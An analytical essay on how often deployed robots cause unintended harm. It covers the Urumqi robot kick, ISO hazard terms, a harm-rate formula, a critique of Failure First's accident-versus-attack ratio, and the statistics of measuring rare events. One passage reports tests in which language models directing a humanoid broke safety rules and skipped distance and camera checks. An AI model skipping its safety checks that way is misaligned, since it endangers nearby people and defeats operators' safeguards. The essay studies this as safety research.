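# How often do deployed robots meet danger that nobody intended? The missing base rate and how to measure it

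## What counts as an unintentional hazardous event, and what would its base rate be?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a self-driving car. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) lists package delivery, security patrols and elderly care among the technology's existing uses. The paper places the field between classical robots, which reason little, and software agents, which have no body. The newest of these machines are foundation-model robots, whose planning or movement comes from a large general-purpose AI model, not a fixed program. Many run on a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a sentence such as "clear the table" and puts out motor commands piece by piece, much as a chatbot produces text. A foundation-model robot may get an instruction its makers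 never thought of, in a room they have never seen, whereas a factory arm typically repeats one movement behind a fence.

Such machines can hurt people without anyone wanting them to. Perlo and colleagues separate purposeful harm from accidental harm, and trace the accidental kind to causes such as badly specified goals, broken hardware and a poor understanding of what objects are like (a humanoid might put a full glass of milk on a tilted table). The base rate of an event is how often it occurs per unit of exposure in normal use, with exposure measured in robot-hours, instructions, tasks or miles. Nobody has published a base rate for ordinary instructions that turn dangerous because of where the robot happens to be. Failure First, a research project on the safety of embodied AI, calls its absence "the critical empirical gap". Measuring a rate requires defining which events count, and an accident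 from June 2026 shows how much depends on that definition.

### The kick in Urumqi

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot was performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, in western China, when its spinning kick hit a boy in the abdomen. He doubled over in pain but was not seriously injured. The robot was probably a G1 from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, a model that weighs roughly 70 pounds (32 kg), according to Futurism. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (中国新闻周刊 [China Newsweek], 2026) reported that the venue had put up no hard barrier and that many children were watching from close by. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reported that the boy had leaned in towards the robot. It added that people program the moves for such shows in advance, and that humanoids like the G1 are still poor at detecting sudden changes around them.

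The reports do not establish whether anything was wrong with the robot. The subheading of Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026), published by Vice, says engineers maintain it was functioning "as intended", but the article doesn't name or quote any engineers. *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet RT en Español, reports that the boy's parents complained that staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* lists the exact cause as not established.

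These accounts fit together better than they seem to. If a member of staff pressed a button on a remote control and thereby started a stored kick, then a person was operating the robot, the move was pre-programmed, and the robot did what its makers meant it to do. That is the likeliest reading, though nobody has released a log that would confirm it. On this reading no part failed and nobody attacked anyone. The command was one the robot had presumably carried out many times before, and the difference on 1 June was a child within reach of its foot. (It also follows that the G1 was probably not acting as a foundation-model robot that day. The danger does not depend on that.)

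### Hazard, hazardous event, harm

Machine designers have long had terms for the parts of such an accident. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 12100, 2010), a general standard for machine design, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance in which a person faces at least one hazard, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

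In Urumqi, the hazard was a metal leg moving at speed. The hazardous situation began when children gathered within range of the leg, and it may have lasted for much of the show. The hazardous event was the kick while the boy stood in its path, and the harm was the blow. If he had stepped back just before the kick landed, the hazardous event would still have happened, but nobody outside the park would have heard of it.

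From here on, an *unintentional hazardous event* is any event in which a robot's operation endangers someone or something without anyone intending it. ISO 12100 and its draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), exclude damage to property, domestic animals and the environment. This definition includes such damage, so a household robot that floods a kitchen or steps on a cat counts. Malfunctions, which ISO defines as the failure of a machine to perform an intended function, also count.

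### Unsafe without a fault

If the most likely reading of the kick is right, the accident was not a malfunction in ISO's sense. The car industry faced the same problem when driver-assistance systems began to depend on cameras and algorithms. Its older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems and is based on the assumption that a car doing what its designers specified is safe. ISO (2022) dropped that assumption in ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". A system without such faults can still behave hazardously because it cannot perceive its surroundings correctly, copes badly with unusual conditions, or makes decisions that differ from what people around it expect. ISO adds that these causes matter especially in systems that use machine learning.

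One of ISO's examples is a car on a highway that brakes hard because its automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The car has a functional insufficiency (here, a classifier that is not accurate enough) rather than a broken part, and a triggering condition (this sign, seen from this angle) activates it. Functional insufficiencies can also lie in the specification, when designers never said what the system should do in some situation. A show robot whose designers never required it to check for people before a kick would be an example, though ISO 21448 covers only road vehicles and applies to robots by analogy.

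ISO separates gaps in the specification from faults because they call for different remedies. A better-made joint, for example, would not have helped the boy in Urumqi. ISO concedes that a gap could also be read as a kind of fault.

The distinction also affects counts, because people who label accidents apply it differently. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes a robot that failed to detect a child and carried on with its routine. It attributes the injury partly to "AI malfunction". Whether that is correct depends on whether the robot had any function for detecting children, and the entry gives no information about this.

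A *dangerous-context event* is a narrower case in which someone gives a working robot an ordinary instruction in surroundings that make carrying it out dangerous. Failure First notes that an instruction that ends in injury is often worded identically to one that ends well, so no filter on the words can tell them apart. Aviation has long had a similar category, controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a sound aircraft into the ground after a routine decision such as continuing a descent.

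### From instruction to injury

Four things have to happen before an ordinary instruction injures someone. A person or a program gives the instruction. The surroundings make it dangerous. Neither the robot, nor a safeguard, nor a bystander stops the act in time. And the act, once carried out, does harm, which it need not: a robot can swing its arm through a space a child left a moment ago. Multiplying the four gives the formula used throughout:

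**harm rate = λ × p × (1 − s) × h**

- λ (lambda) is the number of instructions per robot-hour.
- p, the context probability, is the share of ordinary instructions that arrive in surroundings that make them dangerous.
- s, the catch probability, is the share of dangerous-context events that the robot, a safeguard or a person stops in time.
- h is the chance of harm once the robot has carried out the act.

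The chain has precedents in both standards. Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022) explains that under ISO 12100, designers consider the chance of avoiding or limiting harm, which depends on who is exposed (skilled or unskilled people), how quickly the situation turns harmful, and how aware people are of the risk. All three factors make harm hard to avoid when a robot does a spinning kick near small children. The model of harm in ISO 21448 likewise separates the hazardous behaviour, the circumstances in which it can hurt someone, and the failure to bring it under control.

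Different precautions act on different factors. China Newsweek interviewed an amusement park manager, identified by a pseudonym, whose park clears the crowd before a robot makes any large movement and posts a safety attendant at every show. Clearing the crowd lowers p, because fewer kicks begin with a child in range. The attendant raises s if they react quickly enough.

As an invented example, suppose a household robot receives 20 instructions an hour, one instruction in 1,000 arrives in dangerous surroundings, something stops 95% of the resulting events in time, and one in ten of the remaining acts injures somebody. The harm rate is then 20 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0001 injuries per robot-hour, or one injury in 10,000 hours. If the share of events stopped in time fell from 95% to 90%, the injury rate would double.

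Multiplying the factors works only if each one is measured on the events that got through the previous step. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all dangerous contexts are easy to spot and mild, with s = 0.99 and h = 0.01, while the other half are hard to spot and severe, with s = 0.5 and h = 0.5. The true chance that a dangerous context ends in harm is about 12.5%. Averaging s and h separately over all the contexts and then multiplying would give 6.5%, about half the true figure, because the dangerous acts that robots carry out are mostly the severe ones. So h has to be estimated from acts that robots carried out, not from a general list of dangers.

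The formula counts injuries without weighting them by severity, so a bruise and a death each add one. Any estimate of risk must multiply by severity, as Failure First's version does. The formula also covers only dangerous-context events. Malfunctions need a separate term, since a worn motor can fail whether or not anyone has just given an instruction. The rate for all unintentional harm is the sum of the two terms.

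### Four frequencies that people confuse

The phrase "how often robots are dangerous" could refer to any of several steps in the chain. With the same invented numbers, and a fleet of 1,000 robots that each work four hours a day, the steps come out like this:

| What is counted | Calculation | Per robot-hour | Whole fleet, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous contexts | λ × p | 0.02 | 80 |
| Unsafe acts carried out | λ × p × (1 − s) | 0.001 | 4 |
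| Near misses | dangerous contexts minus injuries | 0.0199 | 79.6 |
| Injuries | λ × p × (1 − s) × h | 0.0001 | 0.4 |

All four rows describe the same robots on the same day, but dangerous contexts are 200 times as frequent as injuries. The robots act unsafely in 5% of dangerous contexts, while only one instruction in 20,000 leads to an unsafe act and one in 200,000 to an injury. A statement such as "the robot acts unsafely 5% of the time" would therefore be badly wrong if it referred to all instructions.

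Near misses are the hardest of the four to count consistently. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and by that definition the fleet has nearly 80 a day. An operator who logs only the acts the robot completed, and not those that somebody stopped, would record 3.6 a day. Two companies with identical robots could therefore honestly publish near-miss rates that differ by a factor of 22.

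### Counts, rates and units

None of these figures means much without exposure, the hours of use over which the events occurred. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, gathered 9,001 incidents involving AI of all kinds, recorded between January 2016 and September 2026, from three public databases. Their total exposure is unknown, so the count can't be converted into a rate. The databases also define an incident in different ways, and the companies involved reported fewer than 2% of the cases themselves. The number of incidents in any such record is the product of the true rate, the exposure, and the *reporting fraction*, which is the share of real events that get recorded.

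Show robots in China illustrate what can go wrong. China Newsweek cites an estimate by the consultancy iiMedia that the country's robot rental market was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and would pass 10 billion in 2026. Suppose that hours of use grew in step with revenue, and that press reports of injured spectators rose fivefold. The danger per hour would then have halved while the headlines multiplied. If journalists had also become keener on such stories, it would have fallen further still. (Revenue is a poor stand-in for hours, of course. Rental prices may have changed too.)

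The choice of unit can reverse a comparison even when the exposure is known. Two kitchen robots that each injure someone once in 10,000 hours are equally safe per hour. But if one needs 60 short instructions an hour ("pick up the cup", "open the drawer") and the other needs two long ones ("tidy the kitchen"), the second looks 30 times as dangerous per instruction, because each of its instructions covers half an hour of movement. Counting by task can change the ranking again. If two robots injure people equally often per kitchen tidied, but one takes twice as long, the slower robot has half the hourly injury rate.

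The right unit depends on the purpose. ISO 21448 gives examples of limits per hour, per kilometre and per parking manoeuvre, depending on the function. Someone who works beside a robot all day cares about the rate per hour, while a buyer choosing between a robot and a person for a job needs the rate per task. The formula above gives harm per robot-hour, and dividing by λ converts it to harm per instruction. In both cases, the denominator should exclude idle hours, because otherwise a fleet could lower its measured rate by leaving robots unused.

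### Hard cases

*The kicked child.* This was an unintentional hazardous event under every account of what happened. It was also a dangerous-context event if the robot performed a kick that staff had called for. The operator's failure to notice the boy does not change that, because s also measures failures by people who might have caught the danger. A kick without a command would have been a malfunction. Malfunction also seems the better label for a case China Newsweek reports from Chengdu, where a robot left its preset path and knocked down an elderly spectator.

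In December 2018, according to news reports at the time, a machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and the fumes sent 24 workers to hospital. If the machine was moving normally and the can was in its way, this was a dangerous-context event in which the instruction came from warehouse software rather than a person. If the machine gripped or struck harder than it should have, it was a malfunction. The harm rate defined above counts the accident as one event, despite the 24 casualties.

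Suppose a humanoid's knee gives way and the robot falls towards somebody. This is an unintentional hazardous event, even if the robot doesn't hit them. It belongs in the wider count but not in the formula, because it is a malfunction. If the knee gives way in an empty room with nothing to break, there is no hazardous event to count.

If someone hacks a robot to hurt people, they intend the danger, so the event falls outside both definitions. ISO 21448 also excludes cybersecurity threats, which have their own standard. A harder case is an intruder who only wants the camera footage but accidentally makes the robot stumble into someone. This still counts as an attack, even though nobody intended the injury, because a base rate describes normal use, which doesn't include a robot under an intruder's control.

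*A user knowingly skips a safety check.* An owner in a hurry ignores the manual's instruction to make sure the floor is clear. ISO 12100 calls this reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use the designer did not intend but which "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". The event is unintentional because the owner took a risk without wanting anyone to be injured. If the instruction was ordinary and the robot was working, it is also a dangerous-context event, and the skipped check lowers s. Excluding such cases would produce a rate that applies only to owners who never skip checks. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate alterations of the system from misuse, and it makes sense to treat them separately here too. If an owner disables the robot's person detector, any accident that follows is still an unintentional hazardous event, but the robot is no longer the working robot that p and s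 describe, so its hours should be recorded separately.

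## Why does so much depend on this frequency?

Anyone who tests, insures or regulates robots has to decide how much to worry about attackers and how much about ordinary users. Failure First's Report 115 argues that robots working near people probably do more harm while following ordinary instructions than under attack. The argument is plausible, but its conclusion depends on the context probability p, which nobody has measured.

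### Report 115, premise by premise

Failure First's first premise is that danger usually lies in a robot's surroundings, not in the wording of the instruction. Barez (2026) gives an independent example in *AI robots can go rogue*: a robot tilts a kettle in the same way whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. The second premise is that current tests are worst at detecting the situations with the most serious physical consequences, because the tests examine text and the text looks normal. The third is that ordinary instructions outnumber attacks by at least 10,000 to 1, since an autonomous mining truck, for instance, gets thousands of routine instructions per shift. The fourth is that existing defences are designed to detect hostile intent, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

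Failure First concludes that unintended harm probably exceeds harm from attacks wherever robots share a changing environment with people. According to the paper, the claim is strongest in mines, warehouses and factories, and weakest in operating theatres with strict protocols.

The premises about surroundings and intent are hard to dispute. The premise about detection has little support: in 20 test runs where only the setting was dangerous, an AI grader labelled 45% as benign queries. The ratio of 10,000 ordinary instructions to one attack doesn't by itself show that dangerous contexts outnumber attacks, because that also depends on how often ordinary instructions meet dangerous surroundings. If one in 100 does, there are 100 dangerous contexts for every attack, but if one in a million does, there are 100 attacks for every dangerous context.

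Report 115 states that it has no data on this frequency and calls its calculation illustrative. Failure First's *State of Embodied AI Safety, March 2026* (2026) drops the "probably" and states that an ordinary user under time pressure "will generate more expected harm" than a targeted attacker. It supports this stronger claim with structural arguments, not a measured rate.

Failure First's main analogy is controlled flight into terrain, which it describes as historically the leading cause of deaths in aviation. By its account, the defence that worked was the ground proximity warning system, which monitors how close the terrain is, whatever the crew intends. A robot could likewise carry a monitor that checks for people in the path of its arm, regardless of who gave the instruction or why. This is a good argument for that type of safeguard, but it isn't evidence about p, because aircraft and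 kitchen robots need not meet danger equally often. Failure First itself calls the analogy "suggestive, not probative".

Failure First is a small project with one human member, Adrian Wedd in Tasmania. The rest of its listed team are sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Wedd publishes the reports on the project's website, where he also sells related services, including safety audits and simulated attacks. The conclusion of Report 115 doesn't clearly serve that commercial interest, since the report recommends giving simulated attacks a lower priority. Readers can also check the arithmetic themselves.

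### Sixty to one

In Report 101, Failure First turns the argument into a formula. Written in the symbols used here, it compares the two risks as a ratio:

**[λ × p × (1 − s)] / [attack rate × attack success rate]**

The numerator is the harm-rate formula without its last factor, the chance that an unsafe act hurts someone. Failure First assumes 60 instructions an hour, p = 0.01 and s = 0.90, which gives 60 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.06 unsafe acts per hour. It also assumes one attempted attack per 100 hours and a 10% success rate, which gives 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 successful attacks per hour and a ratio of 60 to 1.

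All five inputs are assumptions. For attacks, Report 115 takes its range of 1 to 100 attempts per system per year from cybersecurity. At the default rate, a robot that works 2,000 hours a year would face 20 attempts, which is within that range. The ratio would be 1,200 to 1 at the low end of the range and 12 to 1 at the high end, so the figure for ordinary users is larger across the whole range.

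Changing p, by contrast, can change which risk is larger. With the other defaults fixed, the two risks are equal when 60 × p × 0.10 = 0.001, so p = 1/6,000. Below that value, attacks are the larger risk. The default p means that a robot runs into a dangerous context every 100 minutes, compared with every 100 hours at the break-even value. It is hard to judge by intuition which rate is closer to the truth for a warehouse or a kitchen.

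However, the default looks too high for most workplaces. It implies an unsafe act about every 17 hours. If one in ten of those acts injured somebody, a robot working 2,000 hours a year would injure about 12 people, and few employers would keep it. Unless most unsafe acts are harmless, p must be lower than 0.01 or s higher than 0.90, and either correction shrinks the ratio.

### The cautious case

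Report 101 states that unintended risk dominates from the start "under any plausible parameter values". To support this, it gives a cautious case with one instruction an hour and p = 0.001. In that case the unintended rate is 1 × 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.0001 per hour, a tenth of the attack rate, so attacks dominate at the start, which contradicts the claim.

Failure First expects the order to reverse within hours, because it assumes that a robot's compliance with its safety instructions fades during a shift. It sets s = 0.90 × e^(−t/5), where t is the number of hours since the start. On this formula s halves about every three and a half hours, and the report places the reversal within the first half-life. But the unintended rate in the cautious case is 0.001 × (1 − s), and s cannot fall below zero:

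| Hours into the shift | s | Unintended unsafe acts per hour | Successful attacks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.00010 | 0.001 |
| 3.5 | 0.45 | 0.00055 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.00082 | 0.001 |
| 24 | 0.01 | 0.00099 | 0.001 |

The unintended rate approaches 0.001 and never passes it. The reversal that Report 101 claims doesn't happen, however long the shift.

A second mistake also favours the report's conclusion. The report gives λ × p divided by the attack success rate, or 6 an hour with the defaults, as the threshold that attempted attacks must far exceed before they dominate. This formula leaves out the factor (1 − s), which lowers the threshold to 0.6 an hour.

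### Severity

Like the harm-rate formula, the ratio ignores severity. Report 115's comparison includes it, but sets the average severity of accidents against the maximum severity of attacks, which favors the opposing side. With a ratio of 60, attacks do more total harm than accidents if the average successful attack does more than 60 times as much harm as the average accidental unsafe act.

That could easily happen. Suppose one in ten accidental unsafe acts injures somebody, nine in ten successful attacks do, and the injuries from attacks are ten times as severe. A successful attack then does, on average, 90 times as much harm as an accidental unsafe act. Failure First replies that frequent minor injuries add up, which is true but already included in this calculation. A more persuasive reply is that accidents can be as severe as attacks, since boiling water burns a child just as badly when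 nobody meant to pour it.

### One attack on many robots

A single attack might reach a whole fleet, unlike an accident, which happens to one robot at a time. At the default values, 1,000 robots that each work four hours a day would commit 240 unsafe acts a day by accident and suffer four successful attacks a day. If one further attack each year reached all 1,000 robots, it would add an average of 2.7 unsafe acts a day. The ratio of accidental unsafe acts to those caused by attacks would fall from 60 to about 36, and the break-even value of p would rise from 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 3,600.

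On average, then, fleet-wide attacks change the answer only if they are more frequent than this or p is already low. But an average poorly describes a day when 1,000 robots become dangerous together. Insurers in particular fear losses that arrive all at once. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges Congress to prepare a federal backstop for correlated AI losses too large for private insurers.

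Accidents can be correlated too, since a bad software update could give every robot the same blind spot. But each robot would still have to encounter its own dangerous situation before it injured anyone, so the injuries would probably be spread over days or weeks, giving the operator time to withdraw the update. Even after this reply, the objection remains the strongest of those to Failure First's argument.

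### Risks that move together

Report 101 treats the two risks as independent and lists this as a limitation, because hostile activity could raise p. Some events that look like accidents should then count as attacks in the ratio. Safeguards also link the two risks. A monitor that stops the arm near a person works the same way whoever gave the instruction, so a better monitor can lower both rates and leave the ratio roughly unchanged.

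Dependence can also work in Failure First's favour. In a warehouse, half the hours might be quiet (20 instructions an hour, p = 0.002, s = 0.95) and half busy (100 instructions an hour, p = 0.018, s = 0.85). These figures average to the default values. But because the busy hours combine more instructions with more people in the way and less attention, the true rate would be 0.136 unsafe acts an hour instead of 0.06, and the ratio would be 136 to 1.

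### Does safe behaviour fade over a shift?

With the other settings at their defaults, the assumed decay raises the number of accidental unsafe acts in an eight-hour shift from about 0.5 to 2.6. In the report that introduced the idea, Failure First says that it has no experimental data, that it assumed the exponential shape, and that it guessed how fast text accumulates in a robot's working memory.

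Failure First later ran a small test, described in *The U-Curve of AI Safety*. In 25 runs on one small model, it varied the amount of routine text between the safety instructions and a harmful request. Unsafe compliance was high with no routine text, lower with a moderate amount, and high again with the most. The largest amount overflowed the model's memory and pushed out the safety instructions entirely. Failure First treats the result as a source of hypotheses, and 25 runs are too few to support more than that.

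Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, provide better evidence, and no single decay curve fits all their results. They had four language models, all now dated, direct a humanoid through 40 text-based sessions of 100 commands each, with made-up sensor readings and rules such as stopping when a person is within half a metre. With the full conversation in memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke no rules in five sessions and Claude Haiku 4.5 broke rules four times, while the small open model qwen3:8b did so 156 times. Once the battery ran low, however, Claude skipped its camera and distance checks for up to 15 commands in a row and Gemini for up to 12, although both were correctly refusing to move at the time. When the researchers trimmed the conversation history, qwen3:8b's violations fell to 51 but GPT-4o-mini's nearly doubled.

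Agents may lose some rules sooner than others. *Governance Decay* (2026) tested software agents whose long histories were condensed to save space, and found that they mostly lost arbitrary company rules and kept strong safety norms. A site rule such as "stay out of aisle 4 during deliveries" resembles the rules they lost. As a remedy for robot arms, *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) proposes storing the position of an obstacle outside the conversation and verifying each route before the arm moves.

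Two assumptions in Report 101's model are harder to defend than the shape of the curve. First, the model lets s fall to zero, but s as defined here includes fences and bystanders, which don't depend on the robot's instructions. Second, it holds the success rate of attacks constant as the robot loses its safety instructions, although that loss should also help attackers. Both failure rates start at 10% and can rise at most tenfold, so if they rise together, the ratio stays at 60 to 1 in the default case and 1 to 10 in the cautious one. Failure First's default case doesn't rely on the decay in s, but it does require p to be above 1 in 6,000.

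### Decisions that turn on the number

*Dividing the testing effort.* Report 115 recommends that developers put physical-context reasoning and the monitoring of surroundings first, and simulated attacks second, but it doesn't say how much effort each should get. Even a reliable ratio of 60 to 1 would not justify spending 60 times as much on accidents, because the next month of work should go where it prevents the most harm. The 10% success rate for attacks also presumably reflects earlier work on defences. If developers neglected those defences and every attack succeeded, the ratio would drop to 6 to 1. Perlo and colleagues recommend mandatory testing and certification for embodied AI, and whoever designs such a scheme will have to choose a mix of tests. There is little money to divide so far. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that dedicated safety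 funding "rounds to zero", while companies have raised over $18.7 billion for robot models.

*Pricing insurance.* An insurer needs to know how often losses occur and their average size. Suppose that a robot works 2,000 hours a year, that one unsafe act in ten injures someone, and that an injury costs $20,000. With Failure First's other defaults, expected claims come to $240,000 a year at p = 0.01 and $4,000 at the break-even value. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine planned to charge about 20% more for AI robots than for conventional industrial cover. It also reports that China's CPIC sells humanoid cover by the day, week or month. A day's cover costs the insurer more if the robot works 20 hours than if it works two. A commentator in TMTPost's *Chinese Insurers Roll Out Policies for Humanoid Robots* argues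 that premiums are too low because insurers underweight how often customers use the machines.

Insurers care about the split between attacks and accidents as well as the total number of incidents. For *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?*, Hinton (2026) interviewed Yoav Levy, whose company Upstream sells monitoring for connected machines. Levy points out that an attack, faulty software and a wrong setting can all cause the same damage, yet each may fall under a different policy.

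*Allowing unsupervised use.* Removing the supervisor removes one of the safeguards that make up s. Suppose a regulator tolerates one injury per 100,000 robot-hours, a robot receives 60 instructions an hour, and one unsafe act in ten causes an injury. If p is 0.01, the remaining safeguards can miss at most one dangerous context in 6,000, but if p is 1 in 6,000, they can miss one in 100.

Bajrami and colleagues conclude that their tests can bound the risk of violations but cannot certify that a model will commit none. They would leave hard limits, such as stopping near a person, to simple fixed monitors, partly because the cloud models typically took four to six seconds to handle a command. Barez also wants safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, including zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. Such layers are worth having at any plausible value of p, but p determines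 whether a layer that works 99% of the time is good enough to replace a supervisor.

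## How much observation would it take to measure it?

A modest amount of observation could show whether p lies above or below 1 in 6,000. Measuring the injury rate would take far longer, because the precision of a rate depends mainly on the number of events counted, and injuries are much rarer than dangerous contexts.

### The rule of three

The usual model for rare events is the Poisson process. It assumes that an event is equally likely in every hour of use, and that an event in one hour doesn't change the chances in any other. If the rate is r events per hour, the chance of exactly k events in N hours is e^(−rN) × (rN)^k / k!, and the chance of none is e^(−rN).

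Butler and Finelli derive the same expression in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) by considering inputs one at a time. If a program fails on each input with a small fixed probability q and receives K inputs an hour, its chance of running for t hours without a failure is about e^(−Kqt). The same formula applies to a robot that receives K instructions an hour.

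Suppose a robot works N hours and injures nobody. The true injury rate r could be zero, or it could be small and the robot lucky. The 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which the chance of no injuries, e^(−rN), is 0.05. This gives rN = 2.996, so the bound is about 3/N. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this calculation, known as the rule of three, to surgeons reporting operations with no complications.

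The bound means that a robot with a higher rate would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time, not that the true rate has a 95% probability of being lower.

This rule is practical for some targets but not for others. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives example thresholds of one failure per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects and one per billion flight hours for aircraft. A robot arm could support its threshold by handling 30,000 items in a row without a failure, which takes 500 hours at one item a minute, but an aircraft would need three billion flight hours without a failure.

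### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, contains the best-known use of this arithmetic. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to cover 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. For reported injuries, at 77 per 100 million miles, the cars would have to cover only about four million miles without one.

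Measuring a rate takes much longer than setting an upper limit on it. A Poisson count of k events has a standard deviation of about √k, so its 95% margin of error is 1.96/√k of the count. A margin of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 events. At the death rate for human driving, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the same 100 cars.

In December 2025, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly" on a mailing list for safety engineers, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to prove a car safe before anyone allows it on the roads in large numbers, which is a different problem from measuring its safety after years of mass use. Likewise, a large fleet of robots can provide enough data to measure its injury rate, but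 only after the public has taken the risk.

### A thousand robots

Suppose a type of robot injures someone once per million robot-hours, and 1,000 of these robots each work 2,000 hours a year. The fleet then works two million hours and injures about two people a year. The table shows what an analyst could conclude if the counts exactly matched the expected numbers.

| Time | Robot-hours | Injuries | 95% interval for the rate, per million hours |
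|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 million | 2 | 0.12 to 3.6 |
| 5 years | 10 million | 10 | 0.48 to 1.8 |
| 50 years | 100 million | 100 | 0.81 to 1.2 |

After a year, the data can't distinguish an injury rate one-eighth of the true figure from one more than three times the true figure. Recording 100 injuries would take 50 years, and few robots will stay on the market that long.

A test that allows no injuries is quicker, but robots that meet the limit often fail it. Supporting a limit of one injury per million hours takes three million hours without an injury, or 18 months for this fleet. A robot with half the permitted injury rate would fail 78% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate would still fail about one time in four.

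### Contexts arrive before injuries

The earlier steps in the chain from instruction to injury occur much more often. The next table gives the robot-hours needed to expect 100 events at each step. It uses Failure First's defaults of 60 instructions an hour and s = 0.90, and assumes that one unsafe act in ten injures somebody.

| Context probability p | 100 dangerous contexts | 100 unsafe acts | 100 injuries |
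|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 170 hours | 1,700 hours | 17,000 hours |
| 1 in 6,000 | 10,000 hours | 100,000 hours | 1 million hours |
| 0.00001 | 170,000 hours | 1.7 million hours | 17 million hours |

Even at the lowest value of p, the fleet of 1,000 robots would meet 100 dangerous contexts in about a month, but would take more than eight years to injure 100 people.

Determining whether a workplace's p is above or below 1 in 6,000 takes even less observation. By the rule of three, 18,000 instructions in a row without a dangerous context would put p below that value with 95% confidence. One robot handles 18,000 instructions in 300 hours, or about two months of full-time work. If p were 0.01, the same 300 hours would contain about 180 dangerous contexts, so the higher rate would be obvious without a statistical test.

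The shortcut doesn't work for the injury rate itself. Multiplying the factors of the chain requires h, the chance that an unsafe act does harm, and estimating h precisely from the robot's own record takes about as many injuries as measuring the injury rate directly. An analyst can avoid this only by taking h from another source, such as data on how hard a blow a person can withstand.

Measurement also depends on someone recognising the contexts. An injury is usually obvious, but an instruction that was dangerous and happened to end well looks like any other. If a reviewer needs ten seconds of video per instruction, 18,000 instructions take 50 hours to review. Finding 100 contexts at p = 0.00001 means reviewing ten million instructions, which takes about 28,000 hours.

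Small errors by the reviewer also matter more as p falls. Suppose p is 1 in 6,000 and the reviewer wrongly flags one harmless instruction in 1,000. Among 6,000 instructions, the reviewer will flag about one real dangerous context and six false ones, so the estimate of p will be about seven times the true value.

The catch probability s is harder to measure, because a successful catch prevents the event that would have shown the danger was real. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have been unnecessary, so an analyst has to reconstruct from the logged data what the car would otherwise have done. The paper also shows that logs that record failures but not their type can lead to dangerously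 optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

Counting every stop as a catch can overstate s, the share of real dangers the robot catches, if the robot stops too readily. Suppose it stops 100 times, 90 of them for no reason, and misses ten real dangers. Counting all 100 stops gives s = 100/110, or 91%, but the robot caught only ten of the 20 dangers, or 50%.

### When the rate won't hold still

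The Poisson calculation assumes that every hour is a sample from the same robot in the same conditions. Real fleets violate this assumption in several ways, and frequent software updates may be the most serious. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post in the same mailing-list discussion, Koopman (2025) warns that every update could invalidate earlier experience, and that updates may perhaps come weekly. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise accepts testing as support for a reliability claim only if the tests used the same version of the software.

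Taken literally, this rule makes the injury rate impossible to measure. A fleet that works two million hours a year and gets a new version every week accumulates about 38,000 hours per version. A week without injuries shows only that the version injures people less than once in about 13,000 hours. That limit is nearly 80 times weaker than one injury per million hours.

Extrapolating a trend in reliability from earlier versions means assuming that each version is at least as good as the last. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from published data on six programs, using a requirement typical of flight control (a failure probability of one in a billion over ten hours). For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based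 Systems*, add that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the system. Retraining a robot's neural network seems at least as risky in this respect, since it can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change.

An estimate of p loses less accuracy after a software update than an estimate of s or of the injury rate. New software may make a robot better at noticing a child, but it doesn't change how often children run through the kitchen. An old estimate of p can therefore remain usable through many software versions, until the robot gains abilities that lead people to ask it for different things.

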